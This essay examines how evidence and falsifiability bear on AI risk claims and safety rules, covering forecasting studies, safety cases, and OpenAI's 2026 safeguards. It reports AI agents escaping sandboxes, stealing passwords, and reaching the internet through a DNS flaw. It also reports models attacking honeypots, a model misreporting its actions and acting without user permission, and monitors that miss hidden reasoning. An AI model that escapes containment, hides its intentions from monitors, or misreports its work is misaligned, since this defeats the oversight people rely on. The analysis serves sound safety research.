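These replies are sound, but Alexander left out part of Cowen's case. Cowen considered the objection that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answered that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the unusually calm decades most living Americans have known are ending anyway, and a country that gives up AI might get the turmoil without the benefits. He expected many bad disruptions, and he supports and has funded alignment research. So he was comparing two risky courses and preferring one, which isn't a fallacy.

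His comparison requires knowledge that his agnosticism rules out. If nobody can foresee even the medium-term results of AI, nobody can know that the good will outweigh the bad. Governments also have choices besides plunging in and giving up, since they can go faster or slower and take more or fewer precautions.

In *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn*, a reader answered that engineers can tell from a nuclear plant's design that it might melt down, even though nobody can predict what nuclear power will do to civilization. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about whether anyone understands AI systems well enough to make that kind of judgment.

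Alexander also wanted a number. He put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33% and complained that "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%. He added that someone totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it 50%. This rule can't hold for every statement. "Bloxors are greeblic and purple" is just as mysterious, but both statements can have a 50% chance only if greeblic bloxors are certain to be purple.

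*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes a way to report a risk with two numbers, since a single number can hide how little someone knows. Suppose you know that one side of a die has a star and two sides do not, and you haven't seen the other three. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer. If they ask whether a star could come up, 4/6 is reasonable, because as many as four sides might have one. Someone who knew little about AI would give a low first number and a high second number for extinction. Cowen's "distant possibility" is consistent with the low number, but a government that heard only that phrase would not be warned about the high one.

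### How the cost of a mistake changes the evidence needed

In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to consider how serious a mistake would be when they decide whether to accept a hypothesis. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and they should require stronger evidence when a mistake would be more serious. We should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

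Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept anything, because they can report a probability and let officials decide what to do. Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted that the probability is that high.

Heather Douglas, another philosopher, argued in 2000 that the problem also arises in the middle of research. Her main example was studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists had to classify borderline slides of the rats' livers, and they risked exaggerating the danger if they counted a doubtful slide as a tumor and missing it if they didn't. Someone reading a transcript of an AI agent's work faces the same choice when the agent leaves a mistake out of its report and it is unclear whether this counts as deception.

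The effect on decisions is easy to calculate. Suppose that delaying an AI system costs 1, in whatever units people choose, and that a disaster would cost 1,000. If p is the probability that releasing the system now causes the disaster, and delay would prevent it, then release has an expected cost of 1,000p. Delay is cheaper when

1,000p > 1, that is, when p > 0.1%

A developer who is 99% sure that a system is safe should therefore wait, even though that is enough confidence for most purposes. So the duty to wait can fall on the side with the better evidence. But this calculation assumes that delay removes the whole danger. If delay prevents only one disaster in ten, it is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is above 1%. Anyone who calls for a delay should therefore say what people will do with the time.

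The objection is that a large enough imagined loss justifies anything. If the disaster would mean losing a trillion units instead of 1,000, delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above one in a trillion, and nobody can show that a chance is lower than that. Faster, Please!, a newsletter, describes an economic model in which a rational society would give up more than 90% of its consumption to prevent extinction by AI, even if people cared much less about risk than research suggests. The same reasoning can also be used against delay. Cowen notes that AI could help with other existential risks, so someone could imagine a trillion-unit loss from going without it.

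One answer is to require reasons for the probability of the loss as well as for its size. Less evidence is needed when an error would have severe consequences, but an invented danger with nothing to support it still fails Hansson's test of alternative effects.

The philosopher David Thorstad showed that the loss itself may be smaller than it looks. A *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward* sets out the model he started from. Suppose that each century of human life is worth v and that humanity faces the same chance r of extinction in every century. The expected value of the future is then

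v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If people could remove this century's risk entirely, the total would rise by v, the value of one century, to v/r. With a 20% risk per century, the future's value would rise from four centuries to five. With a 1% risk, it would rise from 99 to 100. The gain can't become astronomical because extinction remains likely later.

Removing the present risk is worth much more if later centuries will be much safer. With a 20% risk in this century and 0.01% in each one after it, removing the present risk would add about 2,000 centuries to humanity's expected future. So people who rely on an enormous future loss also have to defend the claim that humanity will be very safe after the present danger, and others can examine that claim.

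### Forecasters who had to name their tests

If both sides should have to make testable claims, someone could bring them together to work some out. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, did something close to this in April and May 2023. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

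The 22 participants formed two groups of 11. The skeptics were nine "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) and two experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

The skeptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could describe the other's arguments well, so their disagreement probably didn't come from misunderstanding.

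The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined this as extinction, or a collapse in which, for a million years, the population stayed under a million or the world economy stayed under $1 trillion a year. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians were starting to take notice of AI, not because of anything the skeptics had told them.

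Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for a "crux", a question that would be answered by 2030 and whose answer would change people's estimates for 2100. For each of the most promising, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how they would then answer the main question. The organizers used the averaging rule to work out what a "no" would imply. The table gives the median answers for five of the questions.

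| What might happen by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: catastrophe by 2100 if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: catastrophe by 2100 if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators such as METR find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
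| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Most experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AI kills people in two separate incidents, the second worse than the first | 5% | 17% / 23.4% | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.1% |

The question about METR did the most to bring the sides together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The answers to six questions would not have moved the median member of either group at all, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests before companies release AI systems.

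The question expected to change each group's mind the most was whether people like themselves would change theirs. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group would lower its own to 6%, but the skeptics would stay where they were. Following one's peers may be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. But people who say they will change their view when their colleagues do are leaving it to those colleagues to make testable claims.

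The last row is a reason for caution about all such numbers, because people who name a decisive observation in advance may not know which way it will change their view. When participants thought about the question for an hour, the median concerned participant would have been less worried after two deadly incidents, perhaps because they would expect governments to react. In a ten-minute version, the same group would have been much more worried after the incidents, giving 37%.

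A low estimate also limits how much a person can expect a test to change it. Someone who puts the chance of failure at 0.1% can consistently expect at most a one-in-ten chance that a test will raise their estimate to 1%, because a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%. Expecting only a small change is therefore not a sign of stubbornness.

By the earlier figures, a delay that removed the danger is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.1%, so the median skeptic and the median concerned participant should both want one. If a disaster were only 100 times as bad as the delay, the threshold would be 1% and they would disagree. Several skeptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One said that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%.

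The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the definitions in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, by Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the study. He found the focus on extinction confusing because he thought it was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. The two groups were much closer on a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years.

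Most of the questions won't have answers until 2030. The break-in at Hugging Face comes close to the question about METR, because the agents escaped their test environment and stole passwords. But OpenAI shut down the main model involved, so it doesn't show that the agents could have resisted a shutdown. The researchers published a version of the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives its subtitle as "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration".

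In the institute's larger 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that September found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to the benchmark progress that occurred.

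This counts against the skeptics' judgment of how fast AI is advancing, but it may not change their estimates of catastrophe much. In the 2023 study, the median skeptic already gave a 90% chance that AI would outdo people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group's 88%. This is close to Häggström's H2, and the skeptics thought it likely before anyone had built such a system. They doubted that AI systems would aim to kill everyone and be able to do it.

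Adversarial collaborations in other fields also seldom end in agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Duties for safety researchers

Navaie proposes eight duties for people who publish research on making AI safe. He starts from a principle he calls evidence-proportionality: the worse and less reversible a possible failure, the stronger the evidence that a safety claim needs. This turns Rudner's point into a rule for a profession.

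| Duty | What researchers would have to do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Register hypotheses in advance and release code, data and models, unless publication would itself be dangerous |
| Integrity | Report failures and null results, funding and conflicts of interest |
| Proportionate claims | Claim no more than the measured evidence supports |
| Adversarial verification | Commission at least one independent, hostile attempt to replicate any major safety claim |
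| Care of data and models | Keep them documented, versioned and available to others |
| Organized skepticism | Make red-team review routine and publish the critiques |
| Accounting for uncertainty | Keep an up-to-date register of what they do not know |
| Epistemic hygiene | Label conjecture clearly and appoint people to argue the other side |

The duties would apply to researchers who report that a model is dangerous as well as to those who report that it is safe, so both would have to label their conjectures. A reviewer can score each duty as absent, partial or met. When two people scored eight alignment papers, their agreement was 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

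Navaie also examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red team's test of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as about 28%. Navaie did all the scoring himself, so nobody has independently verified this finding. He is now preparing a study of at least 30 papers with a second scorer.

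Two of his standards go too far. He wants researchers to treat any catastrophic failure probability above zero as unacceptable until they have analyzed it exhaustively and reduced it. That ignores the downsides of delay, and since no finite set of tests brings the probability to zero, it's hard to see when the analysis would end. He also writes that a model passing a test "may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment", meaning that the model is hiding bad goals. But by the averaging rule, if a failure would raise the probability that a model has bad goals, a pass must lower it.

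## Rules that act on what cannot be ruled out

Some AI developers already have rules for dangers that tests cannot rule out. OpenAI published the first version of its rules, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The framework sorts models by how much harm they could help cause and requires certain safeguards at each level. In cybersecurity, its two main levels are High and, above that, Critical.

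### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classifies a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. Both conditions concern what a model can do, so a failed attack doesn't rule out either, because the testers might have needed a better prompt or more time.

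On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model, later sold as GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level. Tests over the previous few days had shown large gains in programming and hacking. Although OpenAI had not yet established that Astra met either condition, it paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also set up monitors to read Astra's written reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training.

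OpenAI treated one danger as possible until someone ruled it out, an approach Betz calls modal falsificationism. A company that waited for proof of the danger would have left Astra without these safeguards while testers looked for that proof. This rule usually produces an endless list of possible dangers, but OpenAI avoided that because its framework had already described this one.

Taken literally, though, nobody can rule out a hidden ability in any model. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, not Critical, so it must have thought that its tests of that model excluded the higher level well enough. Testers usually do this with easier tasks. Let C mean that a model can carry out the dangerous attack and E that it can do some simpler task which the attack requires. Then:

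(C → E) is equivalent to (¬E → ¬C)

If a model can't write a working attack on a known flaw in an unprotected program, it almost certainly can't attack a well-protected one through a flaw it has to discover. This inference assumes that the testers got the model's best work out of it. It stops being useful once models pass the easier tasks, because success on those doesn't show that a model can do the harder one. The testers then have to run the hard test or assume that the model would pass it.

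In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had. It had not established that the model needed them, but it said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In December 2025, OpenAI went further and began planning as though each new model could pose a High risk, so it needed no test result to start the precautions.

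Acting early is easy to defend when a missed danger would be far worse than a needless delay. The weak point of such a rule is its standard for ruling a danger out. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't give a score below which the company would have ruled out the Critical level, so outsiders can't tell whether it applies the same standard to a model it is in a hurry to sell.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser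 and operating system. It built an attack that took over the computer's command line when the browser opened a file, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

This shows that a dangerous ability exists, but the definition requires "many" well-protected systems, and the post describes few in detail besides the browser and the operating system. The company therefore still had to use its judgement. Evidence from a later model is stronger. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Of the kernel flaws, 588 were previously unknown. These flaws are all in two programs, but both run on a great many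 machines.

A Critical rating does not stop a release. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and on November 5 it released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and other safeguards have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve. OpenAI believes that all of Astra's safeguards together "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Checking this belief requires knowing the argument behind it.

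### The safety case

Engineers in some dangerous industries must write a safety case before they may operate a plant or a vehicle. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic adopted the British government's definition of a safety case for AI, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The claim of safety covers only that application and environment. The researchers thought that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world was probably impossible. They asked instead for an argument that others could check, ideally ending in an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

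Suppose a company wants to show that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company. It could argue that the model will not try to break out of its sandbox (the closed environment in which it works), that the sandbox will hold if the model does try, and that monitors will stop it in time if the sandbox fails. People can test each claim separately by tempting the model, attacking the sandbox, and planting a misbehaving model to see if the monitors notice. But they cannot multiply the three failure rates to get the overall risk, since one clever model might defeat both the sandbox and the monitors.

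OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* came out on September 28, 2026, eight days after an agent in training got past the company's restrictions on internet access. OpenAI now wants structured safety documents before it continues any reinforcement learning run for its most advanced models. Reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, seems to cause much of the bad behavior. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unforeseen complications.

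According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models by staff and customers. They include limiting how often a model may show signs of recognizing a test, having models from the same training run attack the sandbox, and keeping tamper-proof records of what agents did.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes more of the procedure. Someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case, makes their own estimate of the risk and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, the run stops automatically. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, the company must pause every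 run that relies on that case.

The rule about pausing is the most useful of these by Popper's standards, because the company accepts in advance that an observation could invalidate its argument. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the phrase "could invalidate" gives them a lot of discretion. If a run continued after a serious flaw came to light, that would be a better test of the rule than any document.

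Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that the foundations of safety cases for advanced AI need rethinking. They describe a safety case as an argument that a system is "acceptably" safe in a given context. They work at the University of York, where researchers have long studied safety cases in older industries. One difficulty is that the developer of a new model has few records comparable to the decades of data on pump and valve failures that a reactor designer can cite, and those few come from less capable models.

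The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that OpenAI's guidelines were much better than current practice, but that following them all would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about their reliance on listing risks, which leaves out any risk that nobody thought of. He also wanted blocked and abandoned attempts to count as incidents, which would make the safety argument easier to refute. A failed attempt to break out disproves the claim that the model will not try, and a company that counts only successful escapes discards this evidence.

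OpenAI has since let outsiders test some of its claims. On November 16 it signed agreements with four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behavior in AI. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims about "subversion", or covertly working against the developers' intentions.

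| Claim that Apollo will assess | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Training did not give models an incentive to subvert | A training task in which models scored higher by subverting |
| Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion | One such test that does |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One attempt |
| People could detect the reasoning behind subversion | A model that subverts while its visible reasoning looks innocent |

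These claims are much easier to prove false than "our models are aligned". The claim about internal use can be checked case by case, like a claim about the swans in one park, because OpenAI has records of past uses. But that check depends on the claim about detection, because if a model can hide its reasons, an attempt at subversion may look like an honest mistake in the records. "Strong" also needs a definition before the tests begin. Otherwise, anyone could call a test strong if it found no problem and dismiss it as artificial if it found one.

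Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable. thezvi complained that Apollo's access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised evaluators in September.

### The set that nobody can observe

A safety case argues that certain safeguards are enough. Rules for dangerous models usually rest on a different claim, that the safeguards are needed. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley showed that evidence bears on these two kinds of claim very differently.

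Herley divides all the possible ways to protect something into two sets. For a bank account protected by a password, the set Y contains the passwords with which nothing bad will ever happen, and all other passwords fall outside it. If a thief guesses a password and empties the account, everybody can see that the password was outside Y. But nobody can ever see that a password is in Y, because a thief may still guess it later. Herley calls a set "untestable" if nobody can observe that anything belongs to it.

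Now take a common rule, that a password must have at least eight characters and include a capital letter, a digit and a symbol. Let X be the set of passwords that follow it. The rule could be sufficient for security, necessary for it, or both:

- Sufficient: every password in X is in Y (X ⊂ Y).
- Necessary: every password in Y is in X (Y ⊂ X).

If a thief guesses "Password1!", which follows the rule, then the rule is not sufficient for security. To show that the rule is not necessary, someone would need a password that breaks it and is still secure. But nobody can observe that a password is secure, so no observation can refute the claim that the rule is necessary. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without any trouble, but someone who considers such passwords insecure can reply that he has only been lucky so far.

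People can easily slip from claiming that the password rule is sufficient to claiming that it is necessary. Each year that passwords following the rule survive supports the first claim. Those years are equally consistent with the second, stronger claim, and no observation will ever contradict it.

Mathematical proof does not solve the problem. Cryptographers can prove that a method of agreeing on a secret key is secure if a certain calculation is too hard for an attacker. If an attacker manages the calculation, the assumption is clearly wrong. To prove that a security measure is necessary, however, they would have to assume that attackers can do something, such as steal a company's file of scrambled passwords. If attackers can't do that, no event will reveal the mistake.

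AI developers make both kinds of assumption. "The model cannot get out of the sandbox" is about what the model can't do, and OpenAI's agents showed in July that it was false. "Criminals will misuse this model if we publish it" is about what attackers will do. A company that withholds the model for this reason may never learn whether the assumption was true.

Some people try to avoid these difficulties by claiming only that something bad *can* happen. Herley pointed out that "if you don't do X, a bad outcome can occur" means only that anything X doesn't prevent can happen. This is true for any X. Somebody can break into a company's servers if it doesn't hang garlic over them, and also if it does. "If you don't monitor your agents, one of them could attack another company" is also true, but it gives no reason to think that monitoring would prevent the attack. The Critical threshold is much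 more informative because it specifies something a model can do, and testers could check whether Astra did it.

He also criticized vague conditions. Nobody can show that a measure is useless against "a sufficiently motivated attacker", because any failed attack can be put down to a lack of motivation. Calling a measure a "best practice" can't be refuted either, because it makes no claim.

### How measures pile up

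If a thief gets past the existing rules, people add another. If nothing happens, they can't tell which rules were unnecessary, so they keep them all. Herley concluded that new information can only "ratchet upward" the list of measures.

If the list grows long enough, it becomes impossible to follow. Using a different random password for each account is sufficient to stop a thief who steals a password from one website from using it on another. But suppose someone has 100 accounts and each password contains 40 random bits (about as much randomness as 12 random digits). They would have to memorize 4,000 bits for the passwords and another 525 for which password belongs to which account. That is like memorizing the first 1,362 decimal places of pi. People who call this defense necessary imply that nobody can be secure without an extraordinary memory or some way of storing passwords.

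Long lists also make it hard to choose which measures to follow. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts disagreed greatly about which advice mattered most. Without testable claims about what each measure achieves, they could only compare how plausible the assumptions seemed. He thought most ordinary users ignore the whole list.

OpenAI's measures in 2026 grew in much the way he describes. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) reported that an OpenAI model trained to work for long periods had failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access to the model, then added new tests and monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back a larger run until August 28, when new security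 requirements were in place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxes alone. OpenAI now cuts the computers used for this advanced training off from the live internet and monitors its advanced models in most settings.

Those measures did not stop the agent that reached the internet on September 20. It exploited a mistake in how OpenAI had set up DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses. According to OpenAI, the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "control room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

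Each addition was a reasonable response to a failure. But a year without incidents would not show whether all the measures work or only one does. The difference matters because some measures are expensive. In August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing for the new monitoring at about 20%. Herley worried most about recurring costs. Reconfiguring a network is mostly a one-time expense, even if it turns out to be unnecessary, while a company pays for monitoring every day.

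David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework and later left OpenAI, thinks the company has too few safeguards. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* summarizes an article in which he wrote that AI companies need to run "like nuclear power plants or busy airports", with layers of redundancy to keep an ordinary human mistake from becoming a disaster. Designers of such systems expect most of the layers to go unused on most days.

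Herley accepts that a safeguard can be useful even if it usually makes no difference. Lifeboats don't change a voyage unless the ship sinks, so a safe voyage is no evidence that they are useless. He and Robinson disagree less than it seems, because a shipbuilder can say exactly when a lifeboat should make a difference and can lower one into the water to see if it floats. An AI company that adds a layer of protection should likewise be able to say exactly when it should make a difference and test whether it works.

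### Saying when a measure should make a difference

Herley's remedy is that anyone who recommends a measure should state the conditions under which people who use it should do observably better than people who don't. If both groups do equally well when those conditions hold, the measure doesn't help under them.

Many organizations used to make their staff change passwords every few months. The claim that this improves security is hard to refute, because attacks on any one office are rare and a thief may find another way in. It is easy, though, to test whether regular changes lock out a thief who has an old password. In 2010 Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter did so with records from the University of North Carolina. Given old passwords, their program worked out at least 41% of the new ones within seconds, because people had made small, predictable changes. In 2017 the American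 standards agency NIST advised organizations to stop requiring regular changes without a reason.

Evidence did help get a measure dropped once somebody had said what it was for, but this took a long time. In IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), Herley said the mistakes about passwords were forgivable, but not the decades it took to notice them. He advised managers to describe the evidence that would convince them they were wrong. Stating the conditions a measure depends on also shows where it can't help. A password of 20 random characters is no protection if a program on the computer records every key the user presses.

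The same approach works for monitoring AI agents. "Monitoring makes agents safer" is vague, but a test could disprove the claim that "if an agent tries to break into a system outside its task, the monitor will stop it at least half the time." OpenAI has what it needs to run such a test. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test its agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, and added honeypots, which are tempting targets that a model should leave alone. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach these targets in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

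If testers run GPT-5.6 Sol 50 times on these tasks with the monitor switched on, it should make an attempt in about 28 runs, assuming the same rate. If the monitor stops half of the attempts, about 14 will get through. If 25 or more get through, that is strong evidence against the claim, because the chance of so many would be less than one in a thousand if the monitor did stop half. Fifty runs with Astra would probably reveal nothing about the monitor, since Astra makes no attempts for it to stop.

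OpenAI has made roughly this kind of claim. It says tests it ran afterward show that the safeguards in its products in July would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders could check this if OpenAI let them replay the attack with the safeguards on. If the safeguards stopped the attack, the result would still apply only to models whose reasoning the monitor can read. OpenAI would need a separate test with a model that has learned to hide its intentions.

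Waiting for real attacks to test a defense is rarely practical. In an example of Herley's, an attack hits one user in a million each year. At that rate, an AI company would have replaced its model many times before researchers had seen enough cases to judge the defense.

### Whether the rules ever loosen

Anthropic's rules about AI did not grow steadily stricter, though one might expect that if evidence can only add measures. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A new version without that promise took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

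The prediction fails as a forecast of what companies will do, but Herley's claim was about what observations can show. To refute the claim that developers need to pause when their safeguards are inadequate, someone would have to observe a developer that continued without adequate safeguards and know that it would always be safe, which is impossible. The new exception depends on how close Anthropic's competitors are, not on how dangerous its model is, so competition explains the change much better than evidence does.

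Anthropic replies that a pause by one company may not make the world safer if the others carry on, which could well be true. On this reading, the revision states the condition under which the measure should work, as Herley asked. But a condition is only useful if people can observe it, and companies can always disagree about how large a lead is "significant".

OpenAI had already allowed for a similar exception. In April 2025, according to the news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), it said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

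Herley recognized that limited budgets prevent anyone from adopting every measure on an unlimited list. He expected people to choose among untestable measures by how plausible their assumptions seemed. Companies may also choose by price, and a pause is probably the most expensive precaution an AI developer can take. If companies do choose by price, competition will push them to drop expensive measures and keep adding cheap ones, regardless of which ones work.

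Despite competition, a company can still give up a product because of a problem it has observed. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to thezvi, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission.

By the beginning of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were proposing shared limits for all developers, partly so that careful companies would not fall behind. Under the proposal, as OpenAI describes it, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate each time its models were about to pass a stated level of ability. Developers could raise the limits as confidence in safety methods grew, so evidence could lead to looser rules as well as tighter ones.

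Deciding what to measure is again difficult. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

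Anthropic still delays some of its work. It told TechCrunch that it had postponed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and that no safety incident had prompted the decision. Under its old policy, the company would have broken a promise if it had kept training without adequate safeguards, and outsiders could have caught it. A voluntary delay may be just as good for safety, but the company will break no promise if it doesn't delay next time.
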